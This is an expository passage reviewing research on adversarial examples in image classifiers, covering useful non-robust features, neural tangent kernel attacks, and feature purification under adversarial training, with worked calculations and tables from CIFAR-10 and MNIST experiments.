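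On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an image, changes each value by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new training set therefore looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that assigned every image of one class to the same other class. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that each network classified correctly. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

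| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned those quirks, which would not have helped it classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks alter useful non-robust features, and that standard networks rely on these features even when robust ones are available.

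When the targets are random, the new network could still learn from a weak correlation between robust features and the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a robust feature whose value is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1 towards the target. With random labels, the original values cancel on average, but the shift is always towards the label, so the feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that robust features can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that a network reached with random targets.

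The fixed labelling rule excludes this explanation. With two classes it swaps the labels, so the original value of the cat-and-dog feature contributes −1 to the correlation with the new label and the attack contributes 0.1, for a total of −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would get clean images wrong. The 43.7 per cent accuracy under this rule on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 per cent, although it is lower.

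The same sum gives a different result for a non-robust feature. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, each coordinate was on average 0.05 times the label, and the attacker could shift it by 0.1. After the swap, the original value contributes −0.05 times the new label and the attack contributes 0.1 times it. Each coordinate is therefore on average 0.05 times the new label, just as it was 0.05 times the true label in the original data. Given enough examples, a linear classifier trained only on perturbed inputs with swapped labels would learn the same weights as one trained on the original data, and would classify about 94 per cent of clean inputs correctly. This classifier has no hidden neurons, so the effect that Ilyas and colleagues found doesn't require hidden features to change.

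### Why a kernel machine can learn from perturbations

A similar calculation applies to any smooth fixed kernel, at least early in training. Suppose the first model computes $f(x)$, and the attacker adds $\beta\,t_i\nabla f(x_i)$ to training input $x_i$, where $\beta$ is small and $t_i$ is a random target of $+1$ or $-1$. A second kernel machine starts from zero output and trains briefly on the perturbed inputs with the targets as labels. Up to a constant factor, and ignoring terms of order $\beta^2$, it computes

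$$\sum_i t_i K(x,x_i) \;+\; \beta\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_{x_i}K(x,x_i).$$

The first sum comes from the visible content of the inputs. Its terms have random signs and largely cancel. The second sum comes from the perturbations. The targets drop out of it because $t_i^2=1$, so its terms can accumulate. With the linear kernel $K(x,x_i)=x\cdot x_i$ and a first model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, every term in the second sum equals $w\cdot x$. The new model then makes the same predictions as the first, though it was trained only on random labels. With a nonlinear kernel, the new function is a distorted version of the first model's, but it still comes from that model's gradients.

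Eric Wallace objected that the new network may merely distil the old one. This calculation shows that it does in the linear case. Engstrom and colleagues accept this reading if it means that the new network comes to use the same features. They point out that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment works across different architectures, and that copying features that generalise poorly would produce a network that generalises poorly. The new network's accuracy on clean images therefore shows that the features it copied are useful.

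Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on images perturbed using a ResNet-50, with targets set by the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This would be expected if adversarial examples transfer because different models learn the same non-robust features.

Engstrom and colleagues note that a model won't necessarily learn the useful non-robust features in a dataset, and that some of these features may be learnable only by certain architectures. Evidence that real images contain such features therefore doesn't establish that a fixed kernel learns them.

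### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing. He trained one ResNet-18 as the victim and ten more from different random starts. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the victim's loss on the wrong class. His attack lowers the sum

$$L(f,x',\text{target}) + \text{average over } i \text{ of } L(f_i,x',\text{true class}),$$

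where $f$ is the victim and the $f_i$ are the other ten networks. The perturbation has to fool the victim and leave the others correct. A pattern that all the networks use to recognise the target class would fool them too, so the attack avoids it.

With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD fooled the victim network in 99.6 per cent of cases, and 52.1 per cent of the attacks also fooled a freshly trained network. Nakkiran's attack fooled the victim in 98.6 per cent of cases and a fresh network in 0.8 per cent. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class in the list as the target. A network trained on the PGD examples classified 23.7 per cent of clean images correctly. One trained on his examples classified only 2.5 per cent correctly, which is below chance because it had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. It gave the shifted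 label to 75.9 per cent of clean images.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they only ever claimed that useful features are partly responsible for adversarial examples, so fixing the bugs in a model won't make it robust. They also see the failure to transfer as further support for the link between transfer and shared features, and Nakkiran's dataset fits the trend they had found across the five architectures.

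Both sides can be right, but Nakkiran's results limit how much the feature explanation can explain. His attack succeeds almost as often as PGD at the same radius without relying on features that other networks share. If the attacked network stopped responding to useful non-robust features and its function were otherwise unchanged, it would probably still be easy to fool. A network trained without those features from the start might be harder to fool, but the experiment does not test that case.

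Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data contain no vulnerable direction. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images. After one pass through the training data, the network was robust. Once it had fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

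To fit a wrong label, a function must change sign between an image and its near-identical neighbours, which makes the function steep. This does not require feature learning either, since the fixed-NTK networks of Hou and colleagues also become vulnerable when they fit noisy data exactly. Label noise can therefore make a fixed kernel vulnerable even when every predictive pattern in the data is robust.

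### Whether the features are useful to other learning methods

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features should count as useful. They argue that a truly useful feature should help several kinds of learning, since even a meaningless pattern planted in the images can help a classifier that trains on labels. They compared training on labels with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise.

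Li and colleagues used images made with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. The procedure changes an unrelated image until the image produces much the same activations in a trained network's last hidden layer as the original did, then gives it the original's label. Images made using a network given standard training contain non-robust features and still mostly look like the unrelated image, while those made using an adversarially trained network contain robust features that a person can recognise. Li and colleagues trained each method on these images, fitted a linear classifier to the learned representation, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images.

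On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labels and 0.141 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method. Their transfer tests support this conclusion, since adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between learning methods.

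Li and colleagues' results don't refute the claim that non-robust features are useful, because Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness by correlation with the label. Training without labels does little to make a method encode a faint pattern when the visible content of the image is much stronger, and the linear classifier can't use a pattern that is missing from the representation. A low score can therefore mean that the method ignored the pattern, rather than that the pattern was uninformative. Li and colleagues also did not test the wrongly labelled images, which provide the strongest evidence for non-robust features. Their results do show that a pattern in the data doesn't make every model vulnerable, since the learning method also has to pick it up. Non-robust features work best for methods trained on labels, including kernel regression.

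### An attack computed before any network is trained

Tsilivis and Kempe tested fixed kernels on real images. Their starting point is a formula for the output of an infinitely wide network at any time during training with squared error. Let $K_{XX}$ be the table of NTK values between all pairs of training inputs, $k(x)$ the list of NTK values between a new input $x$ and the training inputs, $Y$ the training labels, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After training time $t$ the average prediction is

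$$f_t(x) = k(x)^\top K_{XX}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{XX}t}\big)\,Y.$$

At time zero the bracket is zero and so is the output. As $t$ grows, the bracket approaches the identity matrix $I$ and the model comes to fit the training labels exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and fixed output weights, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \Big(\frac12-\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\Big)\,x\cdot x',$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The bracket here is the fraction of randomly drawn neurons that are active on both.

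For this model, the fast gradient sign method with radius $\varepsilon$ becomes

$$x' = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big).$$

For two classes, the loss gradient is the gradient of $f_t$ times a number whose sign depends only on the label $y$, so the size of the prediction does not affect the gradient's direction. In the formula for $f_t$, only $k(x)$ depends on the input, and its derivative follows from the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore call the attack "training-free". The attacker needs the architecture and the labelled training data, but no network or trained weights. Fitting the kernel machine still uses the labels, so the perturbations can contain patterns that predict them.

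To test whether the attack also fools real networks, Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 neurons to classify either all ten MNIST digits or the cars and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10. They used small learning rates to keep the networks close to the lazy regime. For each dataset, they trained three networks from different random starts for 100,000 passes through the data. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

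The cosine similarity between the networks' loss gradients and the kernel's stayed high throughout training. Different random initialisations made very little difference. Adversarial examples computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves. By the end of training on cars and aeroplanes, both attacks had reduced robust accuracy to 0 per cent. The results on MNIST were similar.

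This result fills part of the gap left by Wang and colleagues' theorem. Their proof depends on the steep random function that a network computes before training. The kernel formula contains no such function, and Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the initial output when they measured the networks. The collapse to 0 per cent therefore came from what the models had learned from the data using fixed features. But the experiment covers only lazy networks, so it does not show that an attack computed from the initial kernel would fool a network whose features had changed.

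### Splitting the kernel into features

The kernel formula also makes it possible to ask which patterns the attack exploits. Tsilivis and Kempe split the table $K_{XX}$ into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector lists one number per training image, and together they divide the fully trained prediction into a sum of features:

$$f_\infty(x)=\sum_i f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\big(k(x)^\top v_i\big)\,\big(v_i^\top Y\big).$$

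The factor $v_i^\top Y$ measures how closely the training labels follow pattern $i$, and $k(x)^\top v_i$ extends the pattern to a new image $x$. There are as many features as training images.

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each feature as a separate classifier. They measured its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness by its accuracy after a fast gradient sign attack on that feature alone. They used accuracy instead of the correlation in the original definitions because accuracy extends more easily to many classes. They counted a feature as useful if its accuracy was above chance, which is 50 per cent for cars against aeroplanes and 10 per cent for the digits.

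Many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust, and their gradients looked like random noise to people. Others were robust and easy to interpret. On the car and aeroplane images, the fourth feature seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The features looked much the same for fully connected and convolutional kernels of various depths, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between architectures. Before this work, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) had shown useful, non-robust features directly, but only in linear models.

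The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, and kernel theory suggests why. On the training images, $f^{(i)}$ takes the values $v_i\,(v_i^\top Y)$, whatever its eigenvalue. To produce those values, the linear model on the kernel's fixed functions needs a weight vector of length $|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. That length limits how much the output can change when the input moves slightly. If two features follow the labels equally well, but one has an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller, the limit for that feature is 100 times as high. This is only an upper limit, so some features with small eigenvalues could still be robust.

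Eigenvalues also set the order of learning, since after time $t$ the model has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of feature $i$. By the time it has learned 63 per cent of a feature with eigenvalue 100, it has learned 1 per cent of a feature with eigenvalue 1. Training therefore fits mostly robust features first and adds useful but fragile ones later. Tsilivis and Kempe see this as the reason networks gain clean accuracy and lose robustness during training. With a fixed kernel, this happens without any change in the features.

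The scores do not fully separate useful patterns from accidental steepness, because one part of a function can make it useful while another makes it fragile. For example, add to a robust feature a large multiple of a pixel that is black in every real image. The sum predicts the label as well as before, but an attacker can flip its prediction by changing the black pixel, which carries no information. Nakkiran considers the formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues vacuous because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but reply that mixtures cannot explain the results of their experiment. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless part, so a network trained with the fixed-rule labels would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on clean images.

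Tsilivis and Kempe's scores have no such safeguard, so some of the kernel features they class as useful and non-robust could be mixtures of this kind. Running the relabelling experiment on the kernel machine, with targets set by a fixed rule, would help tell the cases apart.

### Why keeping the robust features did not produce a robust classifier

If a model's prediction is a sum of robust and fragile features, dropping the fragile ones seems natural. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features of the trained kernel machine by their robust accuracy on a validation set. They then built a series of kernel machines, the first from the most robust feature alone, the second from the two most robust, and so on, keeping each feature's original eigenvalue. They measured each machine's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attacks computed from the machine itself and from the full kernel.

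Keeping only some of the features made classifiers somewhat more robust at telling cars from aeroplanes, and there was a best number of features to keep. The method failed on the ten MNIST digits, where classifiers with few features were inaccurate and adding enough features for reasonable accuracy made them fragile again. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of a standard model are unlikely to be enough for robust classification, at least in the models they studied, and that it seems necessary to change the training data, for example through adversarial training.

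One likely reason is that features that are robust individually can still combine into a prediction that is not. Suppose an image belongs to class +1, one feature contributes 1.0 and another contributes −0.8. The sum is 0.2, so the prediction is correct. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.3, neither changes sign, and both may have high robust accuracy over the whole dataset. But if one perturbation can lower both by 0.3 at once, the sum falls to −0.4 and the prediction is wrong. Testing each feature under its own attack misses this. With ten classes, the output for the right class has to stay above nine others, which gives the attacker more ways to succeed.

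The procedure also keeps or drops features without changing their relative weights. Adversarial training on the same fixed kernel could change those weights, so the failure does not prove that the kernel lacks a robust solution.

Ilyas and colleagues had more success with filtering when they used the features of an *adversarially trained* network. They built images that contained only those features, as Li and colleagues later did, and trained a new network on them in the standard way. The new network reached good accuracy on clean images and substantial accuracy under attack. Adversarial training had already shaped the features they kept, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe had to choose from the features of a standard kernel.

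This gain in robustness is smaller than it first appeared. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and found a robust accuracy of 14.35 per cent under PGD and 12.37 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. When they trained with other learning methods on the same kind of images, robust accuracy fell as low as 0.23 per cent. They conclude that removing fragile features from the data is not enough for robust classification, which also requires changes to how the model learns.

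## Feature purification: how training adds dense mixtures to features

A kernel machine can only reweight the features it starts with, but Allen-Zhu and Li study a network that learns new ones. During training, its neurons turn almost completely away from their random starting weights and toward the patterns that generated the data. These learned features are mostly sound, but training also gives each neuron a dense mixture, a small component spread across very many data directions. The mixtures contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs, yet an attacker can exploit all of them together. In this theory, adversarial training works mainly by removing the mixtures and leaving the rest of each feature in place, which Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification.

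### Data built from a few directions out of many

In their model, each input has the form

$$x = Mz + \xi .$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are data directions of length 1, at right angles to one another. The vector $z$ gives the amount of each direction in the input, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. This sparse coding model is a simplified picture of photographs, each of which contains only a few of the possible edges and textures. A non-zero entry is usually about $1/\sqrt k$ in size, with a random sign, so the input has a length of about 1. Occasionally an entry is as large as 1.

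The label is a weighted vote of the directions present,

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w^*_j z_j\Big),$$

where the weights $w^*_j$ all have similar sizes. The calculations below take each of them to be $+1$ or $-1$.

If there is little noise, a linear classifier can get the clean labels right by computing this sum over all $d$ directions, but it is fragile. When $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $k=145$, the sum is typically about 1 in size, and a perturbation of length 0.083 spread evenly over all the directions changes it by $0.083\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=83$. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore small amounts of the 999,855 directions that a given input does not contain.

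The network has one hidden layer and can do this with thresholds. Apart from some random smoothing, which makes the analysis easier, it computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x-b_i)-\max(0,\,-w_i\cdot x-b_i)\Big].$$

Neuron $i$ outputs zero unless $|w_i\cdot x|$ exceeds $b_i$. If $w_i = M_j$ and the threshold $b_i$ is somewhat below $1/\sqrt k$, the neuron activates when direction $j$ is present, and small changes along $M_j$ do not activate it when direction $j$ is absent.

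### From a lucky start to one direction

No neuron starts out aligned with a data direction. Each neuron's random starting weights have an independent, normally distributed component along each of the million directions. The largest component is about five times the typical size, but the whole vector is about 1,000 times as long as a typical component, so the largest is only about 0.005 of the vector's length.

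This small advantage grows during training. Suppose the threshold starts just below the neuron's largest component. Most inputs produce a response about the size of a typical component, so the neuron does not fire. It fires when an input contains the direction of its largest component at close to full strength. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only in response to inputs that make it fire, so the updates mostly strengthen the direction that was already ahead. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as winning a lottery at initialisation. With somewhat more neurons than directions, every direction very probably has at least one winning neuron.

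As the weights grow, the thresholds have to grow too, or the neurons would start responding to noise. Allen-Zhu and Li raise the thresholds on a schedule that they set by hand. At the end of standard training, a winning neuron has weights of the form

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j} M_{j'},$$

leaving out signs and constant factors. The first term is the feature that the neuron has learned, and the sum is its dense mixture. In the example, each coefficient in the mixture is only 0.000145. The mixture's total length is $k/\sqrt d=0.145$, because the million small components are at right angles to one another, so the neuron still points almost exactly along $M_j$, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

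### Why the mixture grows

The mixture arises from the gradient of the loss. For each neuron, the data push the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,y\,x\,\mathbf 1(|w_i\cdot x|>b_i)\big],$$

where $c(x)$ is positive and larger for examples that the network classifies badly, and the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. A rough calculation that treats $c(x)$ as constant gives the size of the mixture.

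Start with a perfectly pure neuron, $w_i=M_j$. It is active when direction $j$ is present, which has a probability of about $k/d$. On those inputs, $z_j$ has a size of about $1/\sqrt k$ and is one of about $k$ similar contributions to the vote, so its correlation with the label is also about $1/\sqrt k$. The push along the neuron's own direction is therefore about

$$\frac{k}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt k}=\frac1d .$$

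Now take any other direction $j'$. It is present in only a fraction $k/d$ of the inputs that activate the neuron, but when it is present it also helps to determine the label. The push along it is about

$$\frac{k}{d}\cdot\frac{k}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{k}=\frac{k}{d^2},$$

which is $k/d$ times the push along the neuron's own direction. Allen-Zhu and Li also penalise large weights, which pulls each weight vector back towards zero along its own direction. The vector settles where the pull cancels the push, so its components end up in the same proportions as those of the push. This gives the coefficient $k/d$ in the mixture.

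The calculation started from a pure feature and averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, so neither ideal starting features nor more training data would prevent the mixture. The mixture appears because it slightly reduces the loss on clean inputs. When direction $j$ is present, the neuron also picks up a faint version of the vote from all the other directions, which predicts the label.

The mixture's components have the same signs as the label weights, so the mixture points along $\sum_j w^*_jM_j$, the direction that the fragile linear classifier uses. It is a useful non-robust data feature in the terminology of Ilyas and colleagues. Standard training adds a small amount of this mixture to every winning neuron, whose feature would have been robust without it.

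### What an attacker gains

This example tracks how the quantities scale but omits all constants, so it is a heuristic and not a case of the theorems. It again uses $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $k=145$, with one neuron per direction. The perturbation has length $1/\sqrt k \approx 0.083$ and pushes against the label along the dense direction.

Each active neuron's response shifts by

$$0.083\times\frac{k}{\sqrt d}\approx 0.012,$$

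which is small compared with the feature value of 0.083 that activated it. But all 145 active neurons shift the same way, whether they were voting for the correct label or against it. Together they move the output by about 1.7. The output is typically about 1 in size, so this is enough to flip about nine predictions in ten.

If the neurons had pure features, the same perturbation would shift each active neuron by only $0.083/\sqrt d=0.000083$, and the output by about 0.012. On clean inputs, the mixtures contribute only about 2 per cent of the output ($k^2/d=0.021$), so removing them would reduce accuracy very little.

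An attacker facing pure features could do better by pushing on the 145 active directions, which shifts the output by $0.083\times\sqrt{145}$, or about 1. To rule this out, Allen-Zhu and Li use a radius smaller than $1/\sqrt k$ by a factor that grows slowly with $k$. The effect of pushing on the active directions then shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, while pushing along the dense direction still works.

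The mixture also has to be large enough to matter. At a radius of $1/\sqrt k$, the dense attack shifts the output by about $k^{1.5}/\sqrt d$, which exceeds 1 only if $k$ is larger than $d^{1/3}$, or 100 in a million dimensions. With 20 active directions instead of the example's 145, the attack would shift the output by only 0.09. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof that standard training fails requires a similar condition. In the example, $k$ is $d^{0.36}$. If $k$ grows at that rate, the shift grows only as $d^{0.04}$, so the theorem clearly separates the two kinds of network only in enormous dimensions.

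### How adversarial training removes the mixture

Adversarial training reverses the correlation that produced the mixture. In the example, $y z_{j'}$ averages about $1/d$, or 0.000001, over clean inputs. The attack shifts each direction's contribution by 0.000083 against the label, so on perturbed inputs direction $j'$ predicts the wrong label on average, and training pushes against the mixture.

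The perturbation that reverses the training signal for the mixture barely changes the signal for the neuron's own feature. When direction $j$ is present, the average of $y z_j$ is about $1/k$, or 0.0069, and the perturbation reduces it by 0.000083, or about 1 per cent.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove three results about this process.

Given enough examples and a $k$ large enough for the mixture to matter, standard training by gradient descent from random weights produces a network with nearly perfect clean accuracy. The network's robust accuracy is close to zero at a perturbation radius slightly below $1/\sqrt k$.

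If adversarial training then continues from the standard network's weights, the network becomes almost perfectly robust to every perturbation within the same radius, even though the training attack can be as simple as one gradient step. Such a simple attack is enough because the standard network's gradient points largely along the dense mixtures, and removing them leaves no other serious weakness at that radius.

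Adversarial training barely changes the directions of the weight vectors, which are almost at right angles to their random starting values both before and after it. Nearly all the feature learning therefore happens during standard training, and adversarial training makes a small correction.

Within this model, standard feature learning therefore adds vulnerability that an attainable alternative avoids.

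### Why the attack transfers between networks

Different random starts give different winning neurons, but the dense direction depends only on the data directions and the label weights. Two networks trained separately on the same kind of data will therefore have mixtures that point the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li use this to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. In the model, one perturbation direction works for nearly every input, and the label determines its sign.

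Melamed and colleagues' perturbation also works across inputs, but it depends on leftover random weights, which would differ in a second network. The dense mixture comes from a correlation in the data, so it should still appear if the starting weights are different.

A network close to the lazy regime should share this weakness, because a model with fixed features can use the same correlation. An attack that transfers between a kernel machine and a feature-learning network would therefore not show which of them had learned its features.

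Separately trained networks share the dense direction, so it cannot explain Nakkiran's attacks, which fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute adversarial examples to dense mixtures without qualification in the version of their abstract on Microsoft Research's website. In the paper itself they call the mixtures "one of the causes", and Nakkiran's result supports this narrower wording.

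### The evidence from CIFAR-10

Real images don't come with a known matrix $M$, so nobody can read off a neuron's dense mixture directly. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the claim about local weight change instead. They measured the similarity of two weight vectors by

$$\theta(u,v)=\frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors on the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared each neuron's weights at the random start, after standard training, and after further adversarial training. Feature purification implies the following pattern for most neurons.

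| Weight vectors compared | Expected similarity |
|---|---|
| Random start and after standard training | Low, for example below 0.2 |
| Random start and after adversarial training | Low, for example below 0.2 |
| After standard and after adversarial training | High, for example above 0.8 |
| Two different neurons after standard training | Low, for example below 0.2 |

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. After standard training, a ResNet-34 had over 80 per cent clean accuracy and 0 per cent robust accuracy. After adversarial training, it had over 65 per cent clean accuracy and over 42 per cent robust accuracy, although its weights had changed little.

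The similarity is high partly because adversarial training started from the standard weights. Fine-tuning a network on almost any related task would probably leave its weights similar. The more informative finding is that such a limited change raised robust accuracy from zero to over 42 per cent, which would be hard to explain if the standard network lacked most of the features that a robust one needs.

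But the pattern does not show that the change consisted of removing dense mixtures. At a similarity of 0.8, the new weight vector can have a component perpendicular to the old one that is three quarters as large as the component along it, whereas removing the mixture in the worked example would leave a similarity of 0.99. Real networks may therefore change in ways that the theory doesn't describe. The loss of clean accuracy also suggests this, because in the theory purification barely reduces clean accuracy.

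### Correcting features or switching them off

*On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) partially tests what adversarial training has to change. Batch normalisation standardises the outputs of each group of neurons using their mean and variance, then multiplies them by one learned number and adds another. Retuning these quantities can make a learned feature stronger, weaker or harder to activate, but it cannot remove a mixture from the weights that define the feature.

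The experimenters took a network given standard training, with a clean error of 4.11 per cent and a robust error of 99.8 per cent, and applied adversarial training only to its batch normalisation. Updating both the statistics and the learned parameters reduced robust error to 70.5 per cent. Full adversarial training reduced it to 58.4 per cent, with a clean error of 17.67 per cent. Retuning batch normalisation therefore achieved about 70 per cent of the reduction that full adversarial training did, without changing the weights inside any feature. Training the first convolutional layer and the final classification layer as well made no significant further difference.

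The changes in the batch normalisation values suggested that the network had switched off some of its fragile features, whereas purification keeps and corrects every feature. Purification may still explain the remaining gap of 12 percentage points, since only full adversarial training could alter feature weights throughout the network.

The two explanations also overlap, because silencing neurons would weaken the dense attack in Allen-Zhu and Li's model too. If the network in the worked example kept only half its active neurons, the attack's effect would halve, from 1.7 to about 0.87, while the typical output would fall only from 1 to about 0.7. The network would be somewhat harder to fool but less accurate on clean inputs, because it would combine the outputs of half as many neurons.

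In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, every winning neuron has a mixture of about the same size, so adversarial training should correct them all about equally. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) added up the size of each weight's gradient during adversarial fine-tuning of ViT-B, a transformer that processes images as patches. The top 5 per cent of the weights accounted for 67.7 per cent of the total, and the bottom half contributed almost nothing. This suggests that, unlike in the model, some parts of a real network need much more correction than others. However, gradient size also depends on a weight's position in the network and on its scale, and a large accumulated gradient does not always produce a large change in the weight.

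### What the network's own kernel cannot do

If learned features pick up fragile mixtures, it might seem safer not to learn features at all. Allen-Zhu and Li show that this fails on the same kind of data. The neural tangent kernel of their network gives models of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i (v_i\cdot x)\,\mathbf 1\big(|w_i^{(0)}\cdot x|>b_i\big).$$

Training can set the vectors $v_i$ to any values, but the random starting weights $w_i^{(0)}$ determine which terms are switched on. A random weight vector is spread over all the data directions, so the presence of direction $j$ alone cannot switch a term on. If the model's output depends on direction $j$, adding a small amount of that direction therefore changes the output in almost the same way whether or not the direction is already present in the input. An attacker can add up these changes over all $d$ directions.

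The linear classifier is the simplest case of this failure, and Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound covers it too. To estimate roughly how large the effect is, let $M$ be the identity matrix, so that each input coordinate is one data direction, and let the attacker change every coordinate by up to $r$, the $\ell_\infty$ radius. The table gives the shift in the output, and the radius at which the shift reaches a typical output of 1, for $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $k=145$. These estimates again omit constants.

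| Model | Shift in the output | Radius at which it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the raw inputs | $rd$ | 0.000001 |
| Learned features with dense mixtures | $rk^2$ | 0.00005 |
| Learned features without mixtures | $rk$ | 0.007 |

By this estimate, learning the features makes the network about 50 times harder to fool than the linear classifier, even when the features still contain the dense mixtures. Purifying the features makes it another 145 times harder to fool. The first improvement comes from the thresholds, which stop neurons from switching on when small amounts of absent directions are added to the input.

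The kernel theorem gives a lower bound close to one half on the kernel's robust error, whatever the training method. The printed theorem sets $k=1/d^c$, which would leave less than one active direction per input, but the appendix shows that $k=d^c$ is meant. For a small constant $c$, the bound allows $k$ as small as $d^{c/100}$ at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $d^{-c}$. For that $k$, the radius is $1/k^{100}$, far smaller than the radius the adversarially trained network withstands.

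This large gap exists only when $k$ grows very slowly with the dimension. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training fails when $k$ is larger than about $d^{1/3}$, for instance near $d^{0.36}$. At that sparsity, the radius in the kernel theorem is larger than the one the trained network provably withstands. The detailed theorems show that the kernel is worse than the purified network on very sparse data, and that standard training is worse than adversarial training on somewhat denser data. They don't establish the table's full ranking for any single value of $k$, although the abstract describes the kernel as failing at "this same radius".

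On this evidence, dense mixtures are a weakness that comes with learned features, but freezing the features at random values removes the thresholds that made robustness possible. The lower bound doesn't apply to all fixed features. If each feature were chosen in advance to detect one direction $M_j$ with a suitable threshold, training only the final weights could make a model robust. Robust classification in this model requires features aligned with the data, and this network gets them through training.

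### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory needs sparse data. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) extends feature purification to networks that learn a representation before they learn their final task, and calls the sparse coding model a key assumption. An attacker gains by pushing on directions that are absent from the input, and a purified neuron ignores those directions. If every direction were always present, all of them would contribute to the loss under attack, and separating them into different neurons would not help in this way. The data can also be too sparse for the mixture to do much harm, as in the example with 20 active directions. How well real images fit the model between these extremes remains open.

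The hand-set thresholds are a more serious limitation. They let a neuron ignore absent directions, so the robustness of the final network depends on them as much as on pure features. Since a schedule raises the thresholds, the theorems don't show that gradient descent would find suitable ones by itself. The batch normalisation experiment is encouraging here, because the number added to each feature acts much like a threshold, and adversarial training adjusted it usefully. The extension to pre-training suggests that other activation functions would also work if they can screen out noise as the thresholds do.

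Allen-Zhu and Li also run standard training before adversarial training. In the usual method of Mądry and colleagues, networks train on perturbed examples from the beginning, so the theorem about small weight changes does not describe them. These networks might learn the same pure features or different ones. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the dense-mixture account to explain why clean training can help adversarial training. On this view, a network that has already learned the large robust components is a good starting point for adversarial training. The paper describes $k$ as the number of image classes, but in the original model it is the number of active directions, so the size the paper gives for the mixture does not carry over directly to a ten-class classifier.

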